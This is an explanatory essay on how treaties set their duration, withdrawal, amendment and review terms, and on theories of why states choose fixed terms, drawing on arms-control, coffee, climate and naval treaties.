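# Duration, withdrawal and review clauses in international treaties

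## How treaties last, change and end

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Its final clauses, a few short articles that follow the main promises, usually settle when the treaty takes effect, how long it lasts, how a party may leave and when the parties will review the terms. These clauses help determine whether a commitment outlasts the government that made it, but according to the international lawyer Laurence Helfer in *Terminating Treaties* (2012), scholars paid them little attention until the early 2000s. Proposals for agreements between states to limit advanced AI raise the same questions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that early work has naturally focused on the limits themselves and much less on how they would loosen or end.

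When a treaty has no clause on a point, general international law applies. Most of that law is in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which was adopted in 1969, entered into force in 1980, and has 119 parties according to the United Nations. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, so for US treaties it matters which of its rules also bind states as custom, the unwritten law that develops from consistent state practice. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted the text, and its commentary in *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) explains the reasons for many of the rules.

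### One article as an example

The United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defenses against long-range missiles in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty. Article XV gives the treaty "unlimited duration" but allows either side to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The withdrawing side must give six months' notice and state what the events are.

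A treaty with no end date can still allow its parties to leave. Withdrawal, also called denunciation, is one party's lawful exit, while termination ends the treaty for all parties. Helfer explains that withdrawal from a treaty between two states also terminates it. A treaty among many states normally continues for the remaining parties, even if their number falls below the minimum that was needed for it to enter into force. Drafters can provide otherwise, as in the Convention on the Political Rights of Women, which lapses once denunciations leave it with fewer than six parties.

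Article XV does not mention suspension, a temporary halt in performance that leaves the treaty in existence. The Vienna Convention permits suspension if the treaty allows it or all the parties consent. During a suspension, the parties must refrain from acts that would obstruct a resumption. A state can suspend a treaty and withdraw from it at the same time. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the United States did both with the INF Treaty on February 2, 2019, and that the treaty lapsed six months later.

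Article XIV of the ABM Treaty covers amendment and review. Either side could propose an amendment, and agreed amendments took effect the same way the treaty had, including ratification. A 1974 protocol to the treaty cut the number of areas where each side could deploy missile defenses from two to one. Amendment is harder when a treaty has many parties. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so the old and new versions of a treaty can be in force at the same time. The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) is stricter, requiring the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

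A review does not by itself change a treaty. The ABM Treaty required a review every five years but would have stayed in force whatever the two sides concluded. However, drafters can attach legal consequences to a review date. The treaty's 1974 protocol let each side swap its permitted area for the other one, but only once and only if it gave notice during a review year.

### Term, permanence and the right to leave

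A fixed-term treaty expires on a set date if the parties do nothing, while a treaty of unlimited duration stays in force. Whether one party can leave on its own is a separate question, and a treaty of either kind may allow it.

A fixed-term treaty and one of unlimited duration may impose identical legal obligations from day to day, but they differ in who has to act to keep or end them. A fixed-term treaty expires unless the parties agree to extend it, so a government that wants to keep it has to win the others' agreement. In a two-party treaty, a reluctant partner can let it lapse by declining to sign the extension. A treaty of unlimited duration stays in force by default, so a government that wants to leave has to act more openly. To withdraw from the ABM Treaty, for example, a party had to send a notice, name the extraordinary events behind its decision and wait six months.

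A government dissatisfied with a treaty it may not leave can only break the treaty or ask all the other parties to release it. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, knew of no international instrument that expressly forbids withdrawal. When parties cannot leave a treaty, it is because the treaty has no exit clause and a default rule bars withdrawal.

Many treaties combine these forms. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and a right to withdraw during it. The Commission surveyed practice in 1966 and found that fixed periods usually ran from one to twelve years, though a few were as long as ninety-nine. The newer treaties more often had a first period of five or ten years, after which the treaty continued indefinitely or in renewable blocks and parties could leave on notice.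 In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer classes withdrawal as a unilateral device, which typically reduces risk only for the state that uses it, and limited duration as a collective one, which protects all the parties.

### Leaving under the treaty, and leaving without a clause

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a party may leave a treaty, or the parties may end it, either as the treaty itself provides or at any time if every party consents. The Commission insisted on unanimity because termination takes away all the rights of all the parties, but it did not require the consent to take any particular form. As Helfer notes, a state that announces its exit without meeting the treaty's conditions remains a party, and it may be in breach if it stops performing.

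The default rule on withdrawal matters because many treaties have no exit clause. In a random sample of 142 treaties that the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau examined in 2010, 60 percent had such a clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none. Under Article 56, a party may not leave a treaty that has no provision on termination or withdrawal unless evidence shows that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In either case, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. The Commission found that treaties of indefinite length more usually set a twelve-month period, and it preferred a longer period to protect the remaining parties.

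The exceptions came out of a long disagreement. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was writing the Commission's reports on the subject, proposed two lists. Under the first, states could leave trade agreements, alliances and treaties on technical cooperation. Under the second, boundary treaties, peace treaties and disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. His colleagues were divided over the lists, and the 1966 draft kept only the test of whether the parties intended to allow withdrawal. The final text of 1969 added the nature of the treaty as a second ground, but didn't specify which kinds of treaty qualify. Governments that want to be able to leave an arms agreement therefore have good reason to include a withdrawal clause.

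In 1997 North Korea tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee replied that no party could leave the Covenant. It reasoned that the omission was deliberate, because an optional protocol from the same period did contain an exit clause, and that the rights in the Covenant belonged to a country's people rather than its government. The UN Secretary-General, relying on Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concluded that North Korea could leave only if every other party consented, and Denmark formally refused. In 2000 North Korea submitted its overdue report to the Committee, apparently accepting that it was still bound.

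Practice elsewhere is less orderly. Senegal purported to denounce two conventions on the law of the sea in 1971, although the conference that wrote them had voted down exit clauses, and the United Kingdom refused to recognize the denunciation. The United States once left a protocol on consular disputes, apparently with immediate effect, ignoring the twelve months' notice required by Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It is still unclear whether Article 56 is customary law and so binds states outside the Convention.

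### Breach and changed circumstances

A violation does not end a treaty automatically. Under Article 60, the breach must be material, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose, and another party must invoke it. In a two-party treaty, the injured party may invoke the breach to terminate or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with more than two parties, the other parties can terminate only by unanimous agreement, but a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

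The Commission saw that this would not be enough for disarmament treaties. If one member of a multilateral ban secretly rearms, a neighbor cannot rearm in response without violating its obligations to all the members that have complied. Article 60 therefore lets any party suspend the treaty with respect to itself when a breach "radically changes the position of every party". This allows only suspension, so a state that wants to leave permanently needs another ground.

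Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state may not use the rule against a treaty that fixes a boundary, or rely on a change that results from its own breach. The Commission found that national courts had often recognized the principle but had always rejected it on the facts. Finke thinks one likely case under an AI agreement would be a state outside it gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members have. But if the negotiators had discussed that danger, the members could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen it.

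### Procedure and effects

Article 65 requires a state that invokes one of these grounds to notify the other parties of the step it proposes and its reasons. Except in cases of special urgency, it must then wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the states must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without a solution any of them may start a conciliation procedure. The Commission wanted these steps to stop governments from using an alleged breach as a pretext. Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach but carries on as though the treaty were in force can lose its right to invoke it.

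A state that gives notice of withdrawal remains fully bound by the treaty until the withdrawal takes effect, and it can revoke the notice before then. South Africa and the Gambia both revoked their notices of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court.

Under Article 70, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it, but rights and obligations that arose from earlier performance survive. The state also remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and it must still fulfil any duties in the treaty that it also has under customary law. Some treaties add a survival clause, which in investment treaties commonly protects existing investors for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends.

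### Ten treaties compared

Eight of the treaties below limit or ban weapons, from warships in 1922 to strategic nuclear arms in 2010. The Paris Agreement covers climate change, and the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) covers trade. Summaries of such clauses are prone to error. For example, Finke's survey gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X of the NPT requires three. In the table, "supreme interests" means a clause like the one in Article XV of the ABM Treaty.

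| Treaty and articles | Duration | Notice period | Grounds for leaving | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922, Arts. XXI, XXIII | To December 31, 1936, then until two years after any party's notice | Two years | None required | One conference, about eight years after entry into force |
| NPT, 1968, Arts. VIII, X | 25 years, then a conference to decide on extension; indefinite since 1995 | Three months | Supreme interests | After five years, then at five-year intervals if a majority asks |
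| ABM Treaty, 1972, Arts. XIV, XV | Unlimited | Six months | Supreme interests | Every five years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972, Arts. XII, XIII | Unlimited | Three months | Supreme interests | One conference after five years |
| INF Treaty, 1987, Art. XV | Unlimited | Six months | Supreme interests | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993, Arts. VIII, XVI | Unlimited | 90 days | Supreme interests | After five and ten years, then every five |
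| Mine Ban Convention, 1997, Arts. 12, 20 | Unlimited | Six months, or until the end of any armed conflict the state is then fighting | None specified, but the state must explain its reasons in full | After five years, then on request, at least five years apart |
| New START, 2010, Art. XIV | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | Supreme interests | None |
| Paris Agreement, 2015, Arts. 14, 28 | No end date | One year, after a three-year wait | None required | Stocktake in 2023, then every five years |
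| USMCA, 2018, Arts. 34.6, 34.7 | 16 years, renewable for 16 more | Six months | None required | After six years, then yearly if any party withholds renewal |

The treaties that require the most serious reasons for withdrawal have the shortest notice periods. All six with a supreme-interests clause let a state withdraw within six months, and four of them within about three. The Washington treaty required two years' notice but no reason. Notice from any one of its five powers ended the treaty for all of them, so withdrawal and termination were the same act even though the treaty had several parties.

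The last column covers two kinds of meeting. Reviews of the ABM Treaty did not put its duration in question. At a USMCA joint review, each government has to say whether it wants to extend the agreement for another sixteen years. If one declines, the original end date stands unless all three later agree to extend it.

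## Why states put a time limit on an agreement

One influential explanation of why governments set end dates such as the USMCA's comes from rational design, a research programme that Koremenos launched in 2001 with two other political scientists, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal. End dates need explaining because conventional thinking in international relations holds that governments make their commitments believable by limiting their own future choices, which makes an agreement with an end date look like a weak promise.

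*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) treats each clause in a treaty as its drafters' way of dealing with a particular obstacle to cooperation. If every party would gain by cheating while the others comply, as with some environmental limits, the drafters should provide for a third party to settle disputes and set punishments. A treaty on technical standards has less need of this, because governments may disagree over which standard to adopt, but none of them gains by departing from it once they have agreed. In Koremenos's account, end dates deal with a different obstacle, uncertainty about what the agreement will be worth to each party later.

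### How common end dates are

Koremenos tested these ideas on a random sample of 234 agreements from the *United Nations Treaty Series*, the UN's published collection of registered treaties. The agreements date from 1925 to 2004, with more than two-thirds from 1970 to 1999, and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than half have an end date, including over 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. Famous treaties of unlimited duration, such as the ABM Treaty, are a poor guide to how common time limits are.

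Researchers also rated the uncertainty of each agreement's future, calling it high if shocks could substantially change who gained from the agreement or if nobody could be sure how it would work in practice. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that 60 percent of the agreements in the sample had high uncertainty. A separate team recorded the clauses, which made an end date less likely to influence the uncertainty rating.

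Koremenos wrote the 2019 article to answer the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who had measured how long US agreements stayed in force and concluded that formal treaties were more reliable commitments than the less formal executive agreements. She objected that his method counted an agreement as a failure even if it ended when the parties had intended. The United States and Taiwan, for example, sustained their cooperation on food aid through four short agreements concluded in roughly a decade, the last in 1967. All four covered cotton, but tobacco and tallow were dropped from some, and the total value rose, fell and rose again. Koremenos adds that a permanent treaty may require very little of its parties. In her view, the temporary coffee agreements of the same period demanded more of governments than the open-ended convention against racial discrimination did.

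### Learning how the gains divide

Koremenos's first formal explanation, in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), starts with two governments that expect to gain from cooperating but don't know how the gains will be split between them. They can find out only by trying the agreement. Each year they observe results, but those results also reflect unrelated events, such as a bad harvest. Koremenos calls the spread of possible divisions "agreement uncertainty" and the unrelated variation "noise". The more noise there is, the longer the governments need to work out the agreement's own effects.

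In Koremenos's 2001 model, governments care about the future and dislike risk. They start with the same beliefs and revise them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Writing a treaty that covers every contingency is impractical, and both renegotiating an agreement and breaking it have drawbacks. When the parties renegotiate, they use what they have learned, but their relative bargaining power stays the same.

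The simplest version of the game has two periods. Each government first names the division of gains it expects, and if the two divisions don't match, there is no agreement. If they match, the governments choose between a single agreement lasting both periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. Both must choose the same form. A government that signs the two-period agreement can still break it halfway through, and the two sides then bargain again.

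The model's two main results are that, other things equal, the value of being able to renegotiate rises with agreement uncertainty and falls with noise. Both results depend on governments disliking risk, because renegotiation in this model only moves gains from one party to the other. A government that cared only about its average gain would have no reason to go to the trouble of renegotiating.

In a longer version of the model, which has no final period, governments can sign a permanent agreement at once, or sign a temporary one, learn from it and then make the new terms permanent. If they start with a temporary agreement, they must also decide how long it should last. Koremenos's main case was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which had a first term of 25 years.

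### A worked illustration

The timing problem is easier to see with numbers. The figures below are invented, and the set-up is simpler than Koremenos's. Suppose two governments can renegotiate once, after *t* years, and the new terms are then permanent. Not knowing how the gains divide costs them *L* = $10 million a year between them, meaning that they would pay that much to be rid of the uncertainty. If *A* and *Z* are the variances of two bell curves, Bayes' rule implies that after *t* years the governments have resolved this share of the uncertainty:

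*tA* / (*tA* + *Z*)

Renegotiating costs *F*. The governments value next year's dollar at δ = 0.9 of this year's, so a permanent saving of $1 million a year is worth 1/(1 − δ), or $10 million. Seen from the day of signing, a renegotiation planned for year *t* is worth:

δᵗ × [ *L*/(1 − δ) × *tA*/(*tA* + *Z*) − *F* ]

Suppose the noise in each year of experience equals the uncertainty about the agreement, and the talks cost $20 million. One year of experience then resolves half the uncertainty, which is worth $50 million, or $30 million after paying for the talks and $27 million after discounting. Waiting three years resolves three-quarters of the uncertainty and raises the net value to about $40.1 million. Waiting a fourth year lowers it to $39.4 million because the added knowledge is too small to justify the delay.

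| Case | *A* | *Z* | Cost of talks | Best year to renegotiate | Value at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 100 | $20 million | 3 | $40.1 million |
| More noise | 100 | 400 | $20 million | 6 | $21.3 million |
| Costlier talks | 100 | 100 | $40 million | 4 | $26.2 million |
| More noise and costlier talks | 100 | 400 | $40 million | 8 | $11.5 million |
| More agreement uncertainty (*L* doubles to $20 million) | 200 | 100 | $20 million | 2 | $113.4 million |

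More noise lengthens the best trial period and makes the trial less valuable. If *Z* rises to 2,500 and the talks cost $40 million, the best time to hold them is after 25 years, and planning for them is worth only about $0.7 million at signing. Negotiators in that position might as well make the agreement permanent from the start. In the starting case, talks costing $100 million or more would never be worthwhile, because complete knowledge is worth only $100 million.

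There is some evidence that governments learn from their treaties in this way. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, studied bilateral investment treaties, in which two governments promise to protect each other's investors. Many of these treaties let a foreign investor take the host government to arbitration. Using data on which treaties governments had renegotiated, Haftel and Thompson found that involvement in arbitration cases made renegotiation more likely. They argue that governments learn from a case what their promises mean in law and in domestic politics. That supports the learning part of Koremenos's theory. It is weaker evidence about end dates, since a government may learn from a case without having planned for that when it set the treaty's term.

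### Insurance against later events

In the 2001 model, governments are uncertain about something that does not change, and they learn it from experience. Often, though, the facts change after signing, as when a price collapses or a new producer enters the market. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats the end date as insurance against such shocks. A government may refuse to sign if it fears being bound for decades by terms that have become unfavorable. An end date limits how long it can be bound, but the government also gives up the chance to keep a windfall indefinitely.

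The model predicts that finite terms become more likely as uncertainty rises, as governments become more averse to risk, and as the cost of using a finite term falls. A textbook approximation shows why. If a shock gives a government's yearly gain a variance of *s*², and *a* measures its aversion to risk, then bearing that risk costs it roughly *as*²/2 a year. Suppose new talks would remove that cost for the next *T* years, at a price of *F*. Ignoring discounting, the end date is worth having if:

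*T* × *as*²/2 > *F*

More uncertainty or more aversion to risk raises the left side, and costlier talks raise the right.

Koremenos tested the predictions on a random sample covering all four subject areas and reported strong support for them. Her 2019 article compares executive agreements with treaties among the 76 sampled agreements that included the United States. The executive agreements were much more likely to involve high uncertainty and to have an end date, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The difficulty of renegotiating may explain part of the pattern, because executive agreements are more often between two parties, and Koremenos notes that two-party agreements may be easier to replace than agreements among many.

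The two models predict different sequences of agreements. If the uncertainty is about a fixed fact, one trial period should be enough, and a permanent agreement can follow. If new shocks keep arriving, the parties have reason to sign one temporary agreement after another.

### The coffee agreements

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 was the first in a series of this kind. It set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee, and the importing countries agreed to enforce them. A country's share of the quota also determined its voting weight. Brazil, Colombia and other South American producers wanted to preserve their dominance, while many African producers, whose output and sales were growing fast, wanted shares that could change.

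Koremenos argues that the fight over shares would have been intractable without an end date. The end date meant that Brazil could have its large share for the time being and the African producers could expect larger shares later. Each side had reason to keep its word for a few years, so she thinks a finite term can make a promise more credible than a permanent term would. The parties changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent of the total in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 agreement.

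The United States had its own reason to want a temporary coffee agreement. It normally opposed such interference with markets, but it feared that unstable coffee prices would wreck Latin American economies and that it would then lose allies in the Cold War. Koremenos thinks it quite likely that the United States would have refused to join an agreement with no end date. The cartel became unnecessary once prices had steadied, the Latin American economies had diversified and the Cold War was over. She considers this outcome a success and compares it to stopping a treatment because the patient has recovered.

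There was no permanent coffee agreement to compare with this one, so the claim that a permanent one would have failed rests on her reading of what each side wanted. The case also fits the insurance model better than the learning model. Supply and demand kept shifting, and the new quotas reflected changes in bargaining power, which the 2001 model leaves out.

### The investments that short terms discourage

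Renegotiating a treaty takes diplomats' time, but its effect on what countries do before the talks may matter more. The economist Bård Harstad modelled this effect in *Climate Contracts* (2012). In his model, countries negotiate limits on their emissions, but each decides for itself how much to invest in green technology. They invest too little if the agreement is short or close to expiring.

The hold-up problem is the loss of incentive to invest when the gains may be bargained away at the next negotiation. A country that has built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so at the next talks the others press it to accept a smaller emissions allowance, while a country that has built nothing can argue that deep cuts would hurt it badly and gets a larger one. Governments expect this, so they build less. Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) cites a 2008 *New York Times* report in which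 countries seeking concessions complained that nations like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

In the model, a country's energy use is its fossil energy plus its renewable capacity. It benefits from the energy, suffers from the world's accumulated greenhouse gases and pays a price *k* for each unit of capacity it builds. The treaty can limit emissions but not investment, because outsiders can't reliably verify every aspect of a country's research and development. Countries underinvest even without a treaty, because if one builds capacity and burns less fuel, the damage from an extra ton of emissions falls and the others respond by burning more.

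A short agreement makes this worse. The countries build first and bargain afterwards, and since energy is worth the same to all of them, the bargain gives each the same total energy use whatever it has built. Extra capacity therefore comes straight off the builder's emission allowance. The expected agreement also makes the climate problem less severe, which removes another reason to invest. Writing *R* for total capacity, Harstad finds:

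*R* (short agreement) < *R* (no agreement) < *R* (best for all)

All the countries can end up worse off than if they had never negotiated. This is more likely when there are many countries and the technology lasts a long time, because the lost investment then does more harm.

Countries have less incentive to build capacity just before an agreement expires, and a longer agreement postpones this problem. Suppose a unit of capacity costs *k* to build, a fraction *r* of it survives to the next period, and countries discount the next period by a factor δ. In the middle of a term, a country that builds an extra unit today can build *r* fewer units tomorrow, so its net cost is (1 − δ*r*)*k*. In the final period, the next allowances are still open to negotiation, and all *n* countries will share the benefit of the surviving capacity. The builder counts only its own part of that benefit, so its net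 cost is higher, at (1 − δ*r*/*n*)*k*.

For example, with ten countries, a discount factor of 0.95 and equipment that keeps 90 percent of its capacity from one period to the next, the effective cost of a unit is about 0.15*k* in mid-term and 0.91*k* in the final period, more than six times as much. Harstad's remedy within a fixed term is to tighten emission limits as the end approaches, because a country with a small allowance has to build renewables if it wants enough energy. For the same reason, a shorter agreement needs deeper cuts than a longer one.

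The coffee quotas suggest that the hold-up problem depends on how investment affects a country's position in the next round of bargaining. In the climate model, a country that has invested gets a smaller allowance in that round, so it has a reason to invest less. African coffee producers had, if anything, a reason to expand, because their growing output strengthened their case for larger quotas.

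### Finding the best length

Even if longer terms protect investment, Harstad argues that countries should not sign permanent agreements because nobody knows what the emission limits ought to be 500 years from now. He draws on a 1987 paper by Milton Harris and Bengt Holmstrom, who studied contracts that are costly to rewrite. In their model, shocks accumulate, so a contract's terms fit circumstances less well over time. The best contract term is therefore shorter when uncertainty is greater and longer when rewriting costs more.

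Harstad puts the loss of investment in place of the cost of rewriting. In each period a random shock with variance σ² adds to the stock of greenhouse gases or subtracts from it. If the countries can observe the shocks but cannot write a treaty whose limits depend on them, the best term is finite only if:

σ² > (*rk*)² × δ(1 − *p*²)(1 − δ*p*²)(1 − 1/*n*)² / (*bcp*²)

Here *p* is the share of greenhouse gases that persists from one period to the next, *b* measures how steeply the value of extra energy falls, and *c* measures how steeply climate damage rises. The left side is the uncertainty, and the right side reflects the harm from hold-up. A single country (*n* = 1) cannot be held up by others, so the right side is zero and any uncertainty favors a finite term. Expensive, durable technology raises *rk* and strengthens the case for a permanent agreement. If greenhouse gases disappeared quickly,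 *p* would be close to zero and the right side would be very large, because past shocks would no longer matter and there would be little to update.

If the parties can verify the shocks, however, they can write limits that adjust to events by a formula, and a permanent agreement is best no matter how large the uncertainty is. Koremenos assumes that such fully contingent treaties are too difficult to write. In both bodies of work, the case for an end date therefore depends on how far a treaty can provide for future events.

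Even an agreement that can cover little does not have to lapse. Harstad considers it better to keep the old limits in force while the parties negotiate new ones. If the old limits are strict, a country that has not invested will badly need to change them and will bargain from a weak position, so every country has a reason to invest beforehand. The parties can then relax the limits to suit current conditions. In the model, this procedure can produce the best possible outcome, even if governments repeatedly promise strict limits and then loosen them.

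### Short terms as a threat

The length of an agreement can also affect who joins. In the simplest economic models of climate treaties, at most three countries take part. As more join, each member has to make larger emissions cuts, and the amount a country saves by staying out grows faster than the harm it suffers when the remaining members ease their cuts. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, found that much larger groups can form if members choose how long the agreement lasts.

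If every country expected to join does so, the members sign a long agreement and avoid the hold-up problem. If one country stays out, the others sign a short agreement and wait for it to join at the next round. Until then, every country invests less, and the one that stayed out suffers from the resulting emissions too. This threat makes free riding less attractive, and if it works, the members never have to carry it out. Battaglini and Harstad also showed that a treaty that set investment as well as emissions would remove the hold-up problem and therefore the threat, so most countries would stay out.

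For a group of *m* countries to hold together, each must prefer joining to staying out for a round. The threat must also be believable, meaning that the remaining members really would choose a short agreement over locking in a smaller group. Harstad states the two conditions as:

*m* ≤ 3 + 2δ/(χ − δ)

*m* ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √((χ + δ)/(χ + 1)))

The symbol χ compares how steeply the cost of investment rises with how steeply the benefit of energy falls. With δ = 0.9 and χ = 1, the first condition allows 21 countries and the second allows 40, so the largest possible group is 21. If χ is 2, the first condition allows only four.

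The result also depends on timing. Harstad reports that when Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) changed the order of events so that short agreements caused no hold-up, the large groups disappeared. There is little history to test any of this against, since Harstad counts only two global climate agreements, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Kyoto's two commitment periods lasted five and eight years. The second was eight years long to avoid a gap before the Paris pledges took effect, a reason that has little to do with investment incentives.

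### Longer horizons and harder bargaining

Besides protecting investment, another argument for a long term is that it helps with enforcement. No higher authority can make governments keep their promises, so they often rely on the threat that if one cheats, the others will stop cooperating too. The threat deters only governments that expect to go on dealing with each other and care about the results. Political scientists call this expectation the shadow of the future, and many concluded in the 1980s that lengthening it would make cooperation more likely.

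Fearon (1998) pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that governments have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. There are nearly always several possible treaties that all sides would prefer to none, but the sides disagree about which is best. Each may hold out in the hope that the other gives way, and neither knows how little the other would accept. Fearon's model has a bargaining phase followed by an enforcement phase. When governments give more weight to future payoffs, an agreement is easier to enforce, but a favorable deal is also worth more, so each side has a reason to hold out longer.

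Suppose winning a disputed point is worth $1 million a year to a government with a discount factor of 0.95. The point is worth $20 million in present value under a permanent treaty, but only about $4.5 million under a five-year treaty. The stakes are much lower under the shorter treaty, which is how Koremenos explains the coffee compromise.

That calculation assumes that each new negotiation starts afresh. If the first set of terms becomes the baseline for later ones, a government has reason to fight hard even over a short agreement. Brazil, for example, still had more than 30 percent of the coffee quota two decades after the first bargain. The shadow of the future also depends on whether governments expect to renew, as well as on the written term. If they expect to renew a five-year treaty, they can still deter cheating by threatening not to renew it. A fixed term may therefore make bargaining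 easier without weakening enforcement much, if both sides expect to renew.

Fearon examined the evidence only briefly, arguing that his theory explained the early Cold War arms competition better than the older view did. He also argued that nearly all problems in trade, arms control and the environment involve bargaining followed by enforcement, and so rejected the idea that these areas present different kinds of strategic problem. Rational design can accommodate much of this argument, because Koremenos allows one agreement to face several obstacles at once, in varying degrees.

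### Objections to rational design

In the volume that launched the programme, the political scientist Alexander Wendt objected that the research gave too little attention to rival explanations, such as the possibility that governments choose the clauses they regard as proper. He also compared the approach to driving by the rear-view mirror, because explaining why past negotiators chose a clause does not show future negotiators which clause to choose. To decide that, negotiators need to know which institutions work and what they want those institutions to achieve.

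Koremenos answers the first objection by arguing that clauses vary too much, and too systematically, for drafters to be following a single idea of what a proper treaty looks like. The second is harder to answer with her data. In her sample, governments facing uncertainty tend to set end dates, but showing that the end dates helped would require comparing how cooperation fared in similar agreements with and without them. The coffee case suggests that they helped, but it is only one case. John Duffield published another critique of the programme in 2003, and Koremenos and Snidal responded with *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time*.

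Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam argued that the programme treats each agreement as though its parties had never dealt with each other. Governments that already have successful agreements together may need different safeguards in the next one. Copelovitch and Putnam added information about earlier agreements to Koremenos's data from 2005 and reanalyzed time limits, exit clauses and provisions for settling disputes. Their results indicated that this history matters to how governments design new agreements, and that her tests had left out something important. Koremenos argues in her 2016 book that relations between the parties, and the institutions around them, can and should count as part of the cooperation problem itself. That meets the objection in principle, but it makes the theory harder to test because researchers then have to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of the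 parties' history.

Negotiators may also do less designing than the theory of rational design assumes. Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig compared the texts of trade agreements and found that many take most of their wording from an earlier treaty. A treaty may therefore have an end date because the earlier one did. Koremenos denies that governments follow a uniform template, and the gap between economic and environmental agreements supports her on that point. But the same gap would appear if trade and environment officials each copied from their own template. Copying can also be sensible if the old clause suits the new problem. Better evidence would come from familiar types of agreement made under unusual uncertainty, because rational design predicts that drafters will change the usual term in those cases.

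## What happens when a fixed term runs out

In Koremenos's theory, an end date gives governments a chance to correct a treaty's terms. Treaties limiting warships and nuclear weapons have reached such dates since the 1930s. Governments replaced some of them before they expired and let others lapse, and more than once they kept to limits that no longer bound them.

### The naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan to 315,000 tons, and France and Italy to 175,000 tons each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the powers could not start building any until November 1931. The United States, Britain and Japan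 also froze their fortifications on many Pacific islands.

Article XXIII of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty set a minimum term rather than a fixed one. The treaty could end no earlier than December 31, 1936, and a power that wanted it to end then had to give two years' notice, by the end of 1934. All five powers then had to confer within a year of the notice.

Article XXI also called for a conference eight years after the treaty took effect to consider whether technical and scientific developments required new terms. The treaty took effect in August 1923, so that conference would have fallen in late 1931 or after. The powers reopened the terms sooner and for other reasons, meeting in Geneva in 1927 to discuss cruisers, whose numbers the Washington treaty had left unlimited. They failed to agree. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the 1929 stock-market crash then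 made governments eager to save money on ships. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited cruisers and, as Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* notes, extended the pause in battleship building to 1936.

In the National Library of New Zealand's copy of the London treaty, Article 23 ends most of the treaty on December 31, 1936, but keeps Part IV in force with no time limit. Part IV requires submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. Article 23 also provides for a conference in 1935 to write a replacement treaty.

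Under the London compromise, the United States would not finish its last heavy cruisers until 1938. The Naval Institute's history calculates that Japan's heavy-cruiser strength would therefore reach 72.2 percent of the American total in 1935 and then decline. Japan would arrive at the renewal conference near its strongest relative position and have a reason to resist extending the same terms.

By November 1934, the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, was explaining that the powers had to talk because the time for giving notice was near, according to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. Japan wanted the same upper limit for the three largest navies. The U.S. State Department observed in a telegram that the expected Japanese notice had already changed the scope of the talks.

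Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, two days before the deadline. The formal letter, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), cited Article XXIII and gave no reason, since the treaty required none. Saito explained in a separate note (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*) that Japan wanted to end the system of ratios. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, and all had refused. He added that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934), US Secretary of State Hull accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty and pointed out that two years remained for negotiation.

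The conference opened on December 9, 1935, according to the U.S. State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. That was twenty days before the one-year deadline in Article XXIII. The Japanese delegates walked out on January 15. In March, the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that would run to the end of 1942. Under Article 28 of that treaty, whose text is also in the collection of the National Library of New Zealand, the parties planned a conference in 1941 on a successor, but war broke out in Europe before it could be held.

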